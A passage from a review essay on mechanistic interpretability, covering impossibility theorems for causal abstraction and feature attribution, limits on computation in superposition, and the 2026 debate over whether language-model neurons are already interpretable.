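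In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without that restriction, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

Suppose a network computes h = 2A + B and outputs 1 if h is between 0.5 and 2.5. The network therefore computes the XOR of A and B, and it outputs 1 for both h = 1 and h = 2. Suppose someone claims that it first computes v, which is true when A is 1 and B is 0, and then outputs 1 if v is true or if B is 1 and A is 0. To test this, they take v from a run on (1, 0), where it is true, and insert it into a run on (0, 0). The claimed algorithm then outputs 1.

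The map now has to translate "v is true and the input is (0, 0)" back into a value of h. No real input produces this combination, so the map can assign it any unused value of h. If it assigns 1.1, the network outputs 1 and the algorithm passes. There are four such impossible combinations and enough unused values for all of them, so the algorithm passes every test, although the network never uses the difference between "A without B" and "B without A".

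The proof does the same thing layer by layer, and each assumption has a job:

| Assumption | Why the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be counted off one by one | Real inputs leave unused activations |
| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer | The map can recognise the input |
| At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | The map has somewhere to send impossible combinations |
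| The network has enough neurons in the right order, with one to spare in each layer | The map can keep track of earlier steps |
| The network solves the task | Runs without any replacement already agree |

Text satisfies the first assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the second, if their activations are exact real numbers. They concede that the third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

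In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related argument that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, because one can define the automaton's states as whatever states the system passes through. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) addresses the resulting question of which translations an account of implementation should allow.

A proof that a map exists does not mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps for language models from the Pythia family, using the two-name sentence task from the dispute over GPT-2. With a flexible enough map, an algorithm for the task matched models with random weights 100% of the time. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models, which never learn the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

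But on another task, the match with an algorithm that simply copies the first input stayed at about 50% accuracy, probably because the map was too small. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. Whether a match carries over to new cases may therefore be a better sign of a real mechanism than its accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues also noticed that linear maps matched the largest model better as it learned the task, whereas the most flexible map matched it almost perfectly from the start. They take this as a reason to favour linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that restricting maps to linear ones isn't enough. In the network it describes, one neuron plays no causal role, but a linear map can combine it with others so that changing the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control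 whether the verb is singular or plural. This resembles the unused pathway that Makelov and colleagues exploited in their three-unit network.

The question "Does this network implement this algorithm?" turned out to be incomplete. People have to specify which translations between the network and the algorithm count before a successful match is informative, and they can't use the match to decide which to allow.

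### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Attribution methods give each of a model's inputs a number for its contribution to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete, meaning the contributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output on some baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the number it would get from its own function alone. Many people thought these properties made the methods more trustworthy.

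Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants only by income, giving 0.1 at the baseline income of zero and 0.6 at an income of 50,000. A complete attribution method must give income a contribution of 0.5, whatever the scores are in between. In one model, the score might rise steadily between those incomes. In another, it might climb to 0.8 at 40,000 and then fall to 0.6 at 50,000. An applicant who earns 50,000 gets the same attribution from both models, but a small raise would increase the score under the first and lower it under the second.

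Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen at any input, with any feature and for any two ways the model might behave nearby. They keep the behaviour near the input fixed and attach straight pieces further away until the attributions agree. This requires a baseline that includes points outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models rich enough to contain the straight pieces, as neural networks are. The result is

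specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here, sensitivity is the lowest probability with which a user's rule detects a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the lowest probability with which the rule correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. If the rule always has at least a 70% chance of detecting that a raise would hurt, there are models where a raise would help and the rule has a 70% chance of saying it would hurt. Someone who ignored the model and said "hurt" 70% of the time would do equally well.

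This result covers the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could identify which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. For small enough changes, gradients are provably reliable.

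By stating the question precisely, the same theorem also made a simple method available, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when one feature moves by up to 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials will find it with a probability of about 92%. Ten features together require about 20,000 trials.

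*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) identifies a different obstacle, which is that linear attributions fail even on some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, though attributions to whole groups can succeed. Researchers in 2018 had to test saliency methods one at a time, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every complete and linear method, including any developed in the future.

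### Storing features and computing with them

The basic toy models of superposition only store and reconstruct features. A network that also computes with its features needs more capacity, and training runs can't establish the minimum. If a small network fails to learn a task, there might still be weights that would perform it but that training didn't find.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Kaarel Hänni and colleagues studied a network that computes, for every pair among m features, whether both are present. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. They proved that a number of neurons growing roughly as m^(2/3) is enough if few features are present at once. In the basic construction, each neuron reads a random group of features and fires if at least two of them are present. The next layer checks whether "cat" and "car" are both present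 by averaging the neurons that read both. Other features in those groups cause small errors, which averaging reduces. Errors would still build up over many layers, so the construction for deep networks includes layers that reduce them further.

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit used a counting argument to prove a limit in the other direction the same year, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. If a network has to move each of a million features to a prescribed new place, there are 1,000,000! possible prescriptions, and the weights need about 18.5 million bits to record which one applies. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs about 2.3 million weights, which is a square matrix with about 1,500 neurons on each side. The number of dimensions needed merely to store the features grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

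For a broad class of tasks, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, and Adler and Shavit found constructions that come close to this bound. The bound doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the instruction to compute every pair takes very little space to record.

Before this work, people could confuse how many features n neurons can store with how many they can compute. The first number may grow exponentially with n, while the second cannot grow quite as fast as n². Elhage and colleagues had already trained a network to compute with more features than neurons, but more examples like that could not have established the limit. Both proofs, like the toy models, start from a given list of features, so they don't help anyone decide which features belong on it.

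### A fractal drawn in advance

Most interpretability researchers look inside a network and then try to make sense of what they find. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues used computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction from physics, to work out what geometry to expect before they looked.

Imagine a source of text with two hidden states, P and Q. It emits the letter "a" 80% of the time in P and 20% of the time in Q, and otherwise emits "b". After each letter, it has a 10% chance of switching states. An ideal observer starts with a 50% belief in P. After one "a", Bayes' rule raises this to 80%, and allowing for a possible switch lowers it to 74%. A second "a" would raise it to about 84%, while a "b" would lower it to about 43%. The observer needs only this number to predict the letters that follow as well as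 possible.

With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues chose a source for which the points that an observer can reach form a fractal, a shape that repeats itself at ever smaller scales. They calculated the fractal from the rules of the source alone. They then trained a small transformer to predict the next token from this source and looked for a linear map from its residual stream to the triangle. The mapped activations formed the fractal, which was absent before training and became sharper as training went on.

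A second source repeatedly emitted two random bits followed by their XOR. Some different beliefs about this source give the same probabilities for the next token, so a network could represent them identically without predicting that token any less accurately. The transformer still represented them differently, although the information was spread over several layers.

The theory implies that a perfect predictor must distinguish the beliefs, but it did not predict what Shai and colleagues found, that a transformer arranges them so that a linear map can recover the triangle. Applying the theory also requires knowing the source's hidden states, which nobody knows for English. Still, the approach replaces the question "What are this network's features?" with "What must any good predictor of this data keep track of?" For an artificial source, researchers can answer the second question before training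 a network.

### How much the theorems owe to experiments

Much of this mathematical work drew on experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues were responding to many observed failures of attribution methods. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which causal abstraction did better than chance on random networks. The results on the limits of computation came after toy models in which features visibly shared neurons during a calculation. Most of the teams also checked their results on trained networks. Even the fractal was only a conjecture about transformers until someone trained one.

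This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that philosophers or mathematicians could have done the work alone, but it doesn't show that more experiments would have been enough. A score slightly above chance on a random network can easily be mistaken for a defect in one method, and testing a hundred more random networks would only have produced more such scores. The theorem explained why the score can reach 100% and showed that researchers have to choose the limit on the map themselves.

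The proofs also needed experiments because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem establishes only what can happen in a rich class of models. Someone who had read just the proof could reasonably have hoped that training avoids the bad cases, but the results on the eight datasets made that much harder to believe.

### New definitions of feature, circuit and explanation

In 2020 Olah and colleagues called features the fundamental unit of neural networks, and defined a circuit as a computational subgraph made of features and the weights between them. Any vagueness in "feature" therefore carries over to "circuit". Researchers have since tried several ways of making the terms more precise.

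*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, defines a feature broadly, as any subspace (such as a line or plane through the origin) of the activations or of a transformed version of them. Whether a feature means anything to a person is a separate, empirical question. Under this definition, even a two-dimensional residual stream has infinitely many features, so counting them is pointless.

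Joshi and colleagues put claims about features in causal terms. Take a model that sometimes refuses requests. One can ask whether a layer's activations predict refusal, whether changing them alters how often the model refuses, or whether a certain change would have made it refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Each question needs stronger evidence than the one before, and they complain that papers often answer an easier question but describe the result as if it answered a harder one. They also want researchers to say which alternatives their evidence can't distinguish. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from changes in the data can't recover them separately.

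This definition makes disagreements easier to state, since two teams can now say they studied different subspaces or allowed different interventions. Someone who wanted to know a network's *real* features will feel that it replaces their question with a different one. Williams and colleagues, who doubt that a network has one true decomposition, would probably consider that an improvement.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that there is a right explanation of a network's behaviour, which the network itself implicitly contains. This "ur-explanation" consists of the steps by which the network's learned representations turn an input into an output. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer, so producing the same outputs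 by different steps isn't enough. A good explanation must also be shorter than the data in a way that helps someone understand it, which a zip file is not.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ur-explanation is unique, which is hard to reconcile with the XOR networks. People can agree that n₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 and still disagree about whether it is an OR gate. "Closely match" also presupposes some translation between the explanation's values and the network's numbers. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that this requirement is far too easy to meet unless Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict the translation. They also explicitly assume that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and think mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if it is false.

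In the most recent attempt, *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) set out to develop "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits compete and survive during training much as organisms do under natural selection. The predictions depended heavily on how a circuit and its environment were defined, and the obvious definitions did not fit together. The essay concludes that these apparent implementation details are "the deep source of confusion" and should be treated as the main problem.

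CarolusRenniusVitellius sketches a definition in which parts belong to the same circuit if training selects them together. The definition is incomplete, but it suggests measuring when training strengthened each part, which deleting neurons doesn't show. In the four-neuron XOR network, the pair n₁ and n₂ can compute XOR on its own, and so can the pair n₃ and n₄. If training had strengthened the first pair early and the second much later in a network of this kind, that would be a reason to treat them as two circuits. Toy models are a natural place to try this, since researchers can sometimes list every subcircuit in them, as the online series *Which Circuit is it?* does.

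## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons were tangled at all

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Chris Olah had misread the original evidence for superposition. They had found it in 2019 in an InceptionV1 circuit where a car signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and *Zoom In* used it to introduce superposition a year later. After revisiting the circuit, Cammarata now thinks the network wasn't storing car information among the dog neurons. He also thinks that most neurons in current language models are readable, so researchers can study them directly without first untangling them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

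Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Its publisher, Goodfire, where he works, sells interpretability tools and gains if customers believe that networks can be understood, but that interest doesn't obviously favour neurons over SAEs. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview on the site of the investor Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho discusses "breakthrough results in resolving superposition" using SAEs, which Cammarata wants to do without.

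### What the dog neurons detect

Storing a car feature among dog neurons is only useful if a later part of the network can recover it. In the toy model of superposition, the network writes and reads each feature along the same direction. If InceptionV1 did this with cars, some later neuron should respond to the combination of dog neurons that stands for "car".

Cammarata reports that nothing uses that combination. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the new experiments. Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as a dog staring into the lens or the front of a car. The signal then continues to neurons that classify cars and others that classify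 dogs. If this is right, the network was processing cars sensibly and the researchers had mislabeled the neurons.

They chose the name by generating images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 learned from many more photographs of dogs than of cats, and has many neurons for dogs as a result. An image generator optimized only to raise one neuron's activation therefore tends to end up producing images of dogs.

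Cammarata thinks something similar happened with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. His team kept the image generator close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for what suppressed the neuron most. The neuron fired on V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it. On this account, the whiskers that Olah and colleagues saw in 2020 came partly from how they made the pictures. The flames and the spray are the most persuasive examples, because the label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect them.

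The car-and-dog circuit was the only one of its kind in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata says it was the only one he ever saw. As far as he knows, nobody has published another example.

### Retraining the image model

Besides reinterpreting the two examples, Cammarata had to explain why the researchers who first studied InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. The superposition explanation was that the network had more features to represent than neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture instead. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with standard improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

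The comparison is well designed. If a shortage of neurons had caused the tangling, a network with the same number of neurons, trained on the same photographs, should have been about as tangled.

He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has several for particular kinds. Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose this layer because no residual stream lets signals bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable, although superposition seemed to predict that they would be jumbled. One combined ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two covered circles.

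The squeezed layer is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the toy model, only rare features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Tom McGrath found that the model can do best when common features point the same way, which is much like replacing ten curve detectors with one. Curves appear in most photographs, so the toy model also suggests that curve detectors would merge in the squeezed layer. Squeezing a late layer that detects rare objects would better distinguish the two explanations. The 300-fold range of sizes comes closer to that test because it includes the late layers.

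Another old image network, AlexNet, provides contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and reports that the neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is another badly built network, but then his conclusion would apply only to well-built networks.

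### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Some neurons still seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up new meanings during training that branch off from its earlier ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". Later in training it also fired on "diy", and eventually on "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could reasonably call its meanings unrelated.

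Cammarata had suggested the idea in a 2021 paper on image neurons, but he hadn't yet observed how neurons change during training. Superposition and recursive generalization predict different changes. Under superposition, a neuron can take on any new meaning that rarely occurs together with its old one, while under recursive generalization, each new meaning should be close to one the neuron already has. Researchers can check this on versions of a model saved during training, whereas a larger collection of fully trained neurons would fit both explanations. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find. They too had taken on new meanings close to their existing ones.

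It is hard to decide which meanings count as neighbouring. Leiphone describes a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. If colour, shape and shared scenery all count as links, an inventive person can connect almost any two objects in a few steps. One could control for this by asking people to invent such chains for random pairs of meanings and seeing how often they succeed. This control is worth running because Heap and colleagues found that SAE entries from random transformers also received plausible explanations. The order of events in saved models is stronger evidence than a plausible chain, provided that someone predicts the next step before looking.

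### Ninety per cent of what?

In 2023, few people thought neurons in language models were readable. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

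His 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, gives very different figures. By his estimate, about 90% of "neuron poles" do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related things, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in most current language models compute two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and combine them:

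activation = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

The first sum, g, works as a gate. When g is 4, the activation is about 11.8 if u is 3 and about −11.8 if u is −3. When g is −4, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation is only −0.2 if u is 3. A large positive activation adds the neuron's output weights to the stream and a large negative one subtracts them, so it makes sense to study the two separately.

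But a layer can also score well on a count of poles while using superposition. In the toy model, the simplest form of superposition stores "cat" as positive values of one hidden number and "car" as negative values. An auditor counting poles would find two poles with one job each. If the two poles of a neuron often have unrelated jobs, a layer could represent nearly twice as many features as it has neurons and still score 90%. Sometimes the jobs are related, as with V shapes and round shapes. Counting whole neurons would also lower the score. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one main job in about 81% of neurons.

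Cammarata acknowledges that the share also depends on what counts as "one thing". One neuron fires strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of that era. An auditor would find one job by looking only at strong firing, but several related jobs by including weak firing. He also asks whether responding to closely related idioms in two languages should count as one job or two. He thinks that about 97% of the neurons in the small samples he has studied more closely are not arbitrary mixtures when they fire strongly, but that is a looser criterion than having one main job.

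He doesn't think much in interpretability depends on the exact number, and says he restored it to the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. He is more interested in why things share a neuron. That is a reasonable priority, but most people who repeat the 90% figure will leave out the reasoning behind it. The situation resembles that of the SAE dictionaries, which had either one entry for San Francisco or eleven.

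The difference between 1.7 and 90 also can't be read as progress in understanding, because between 2023 and 2026 the models changed, the tools improved, and the criterion became more generous in some respects. Someone could separate these effects by running the new audit on the old models, which are small enough that this would take little compute.

### An earlier comparison that missed the neurons

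Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, had defended the use of neurons a year before Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many parts of a model one needs to keep to preserve a behaviour. Earlier comparisons had suggested that circuits made of SAE features could be much smaller than those made of neurons.

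Arora and colleagues found that those comparisons had mostly used the numbers an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, after the output weights have mixed all the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. For the single neuron in the miniature model at the start of this reference, this means using the pair (3, −1) instead of the activation 1. When Arora and colleagues used activations, their circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

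Their main test was verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the difference between the two verbs' scores. Arora and colleagues set everything outside a proposed circuit to its average activation, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing).

If the whole model gives a difference of 4, a fully averaged model gives 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. A second test removed the circuit and left the rest of the model, to check that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

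The confusion was over the word "neuron", which people had thought was the one clear term in the debate. More comparisons like the earlier ones would have kept showing that SAEs did better. Experiments exposed the mistake only after someone asked which numbers the word referred to.

### One model, then twenty-three

Goodfire published its technical results four weeks after the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sets out three ways neurons might have proved unmanageable. Single neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might fire strongly on too many kinds of input, or they might be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict when they fire. The results would have shown any of these problems, so this is a much clearer test than asking whether neurons are "clean".

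Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many smaller networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

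- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token. Putting those guesses in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, when the neuron was firing strongly.
- A model used the description to write new text, and made neurons fire more strongly than they did anywhere in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

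Writing new text is the most impressive test, because a description that merely fits old examples would probably fail it. The 95% is easier to overrate, because the comparison is with random text, and it takes little knowledge of a *Titanic* neuron to tell a passage about the ship from a recipe. The figure can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose it does so in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

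Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". They sort a neuron's activity by its role, defined by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and treat similarity of meaning as secondary. Researchers who disagree about whether two meanings are related can then measure the roles. They must still decide how different two roles have to be to count as separate.

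All the sparsity figures came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, another group, inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters to see whether the figures held more widely. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, the group found the smallest share of neurons that each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

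The number of neurons nevertheless rose in every family:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, while the share to be read for each token falls by less than half, so the number to be read still rises. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line label that a person could read in ten seconds, reading the 286,000 labels for a single token would take 33 days nonstop.

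These results concern the length of an explanation, so they don't contradict the claim that each neuron is readable. They also don't contradict Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron circuit, which only has to preserve a preference for "have" over "has". That requires only the neurons that distinguish singular from plural, with everything else held at its average, whereas preserving the loss on ordinary text requires a model to keep its knowledge of everything the text is about.

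inneratom-ai found two reasons to be careful with the 92.2% as well. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With its neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. And expert neurons may look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

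### What a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it fires for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects, and an automatic description based only on when it fires doesn't mention the name.

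In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

The 1% figure concerns a different question from the one people asked in 2020. Shone and Dunlap's measure tests whether one can read what a neuron contributes, but not whether the neuron contributes it in appropriate contexts. The miniature model's neuron fires on both France and computer code, and it always adds (3, −1), which raises the score of "Paris". By their measure the neuron is clean, even though it also raises that score in the middle of a program, where other parts of the model would have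 to cancel the effect.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks and report moderate success. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models through neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. Neurons require no additional training, so roughly matching methods that do is a respectable result.

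### Readable parts and an unexplained whole

Cammarata's essay drew excited reactions, and one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Others were unimpressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, reports that Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against its sceptics, considers the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. His criticism was fairer in October than after Tigges and colleagues published their tests in November.

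Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata's figure of 90% counts parts with a recognisable job, while Hilton wants an account of how the parts produce the model's behaviour. Knowing what the parts do may not explain that behaviour. In its own 16-neuron network, ARC could explain several neurons but not the network's accuracy. Cammarata calls his retrained image model the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. ARC would test that understanding by asking him to estimate the model's accuracy without running it.

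Neel Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he also called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. In the same coverage, Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. This concession is important because a complete list of what single neurons do might explain little of a model's reasoning if that reasoning depends mainly on combinations.

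In another objection, testingthewaters asks which documents Goodfire used, because people need interpretability most when a model does something unexpected. The post suggests trying neuron descriptions on random nonsense, new patterns that a model must learn from its prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training. It also proposes that a successful explanation should tell someone more than they could learn by reading the prompt, which a *Titanic* neuron firing on a passage about the *Titanic* doesn't do.

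### Superposition in one place and not another

Linda Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers only networks near full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a network with spare capacity.

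One reason is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, based on the 23-model test, where 286,000 neurons were 21.5% of its total. They all write to a stream that is only thousands of numbers wide, so their output directions have to overlap even if each neuron has a single job. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Mathematicians have shown that computing with overlapping features is possible within limits, but not that it is useful enough for training to produce it.

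The remaining reason comes from a method that splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues looked for a set of parts of which only a small fraction is needed on any one input. Linsefors points out that the method found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If a layer performed more computations than it has neurons, the method should have found more parts than neurons. Linsefors is one of that paper's authors, so the evidence isn't independent. The number of parts may also depend on the method's settings, as the number of SAE entries does.

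This position splits up a question that people had usually asked about a whole network. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition by the dimensions of a network's activations, and a model has several sets of activations, so the question can be asked about each set separately. Goodfire's CTO, Dan Balsam, had already made a similar division in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, where he describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable and expects researchers to need a different tool for the residual stream. If so, Cammarata's evidence about neurons and Liu and colleagues' evidence about overlapping token directions can both hold. Linsefors goes further and doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

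### One circuit and six years of work

Besides the car-and-dog circuit, researchers had other reasons to believe that neurons were tangled. They had seen many neurons that they couldn't interpret, and the toy model had shown that superposition was possible. But the circuit was the example that seemed to show it happening in a real network, and later work treated the matter as mostly settled. In 2022, an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread called the failure to understand MLP layers a major blocker, and offered superposition as one plausible explanation. A year later, Bricken and colleagues wrote in the same publication that they looked for more features than neurons because "we believe that the MLP layer likely uses superposition". In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still listed polysemantic neurons as an obstacle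 to reading a model's weights.

The SAE programme was unlikely to correct the belief that neurons were tangled. Experimenters chose dictionaries with more entries than the model had neurons, and training filled those entries with features. Larger dictionaries gave longer lists of features, which seemed to confirm that the neurons had obscured some of them. Only someone who still thought the neurons were worth studying would have compared them with the SAE features. Leiphone reports that Cammarata did so and found that the features responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did.

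Experiments did eventually change his mind, so people who want more experiments can fairly cite this case. He retrained networks, ablated circuits and watched neurons grow, and within six weeks others had tested parts of his account on many more models. But the decisive check on the 2020 circuit was to look for a neuron that reads the combination of dog neurons. The network dates from 2014, and researchers could have made this check at any time, but they ran thousands of later experiments that all took the answer for granted.

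inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim next. The people doing the labelling will have to decide whether idioms in two languages are one job, and whether a neuron for the *Titanic* has a second job when it fires weakly on steam engines. Unless they settle this with Cammarata beforehand, they could arrive at 60% without either side having made a mistake.

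## Experiments run by AI agents: what greater volume adds

Researchers had classified one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. An AI agent studying the same head repeatedly failed to find this pattern. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, who had built the agent, then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026).

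This episode contains every step of an interpretability study. Someone chooses a question (what does this head do?) and decides what would count as an answer (how often must a head attend to the previous token for the label to apply?). They run tests, compare the results with rival descriptions, and decide whether the label was a good one. Here the agent ran the tests, and people asked whether the label still fitted. If agents make researcher hours plentiful, they may speed up some of these steps much more than others.

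### From descriptions to hypotheses

Running tests was the first part of the work to be automated. In the project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, one language model read passages on which a neuron fired and wrote a description of the neuron. Each description was scored by how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from it alone. The cost of this kind of work soon fell. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

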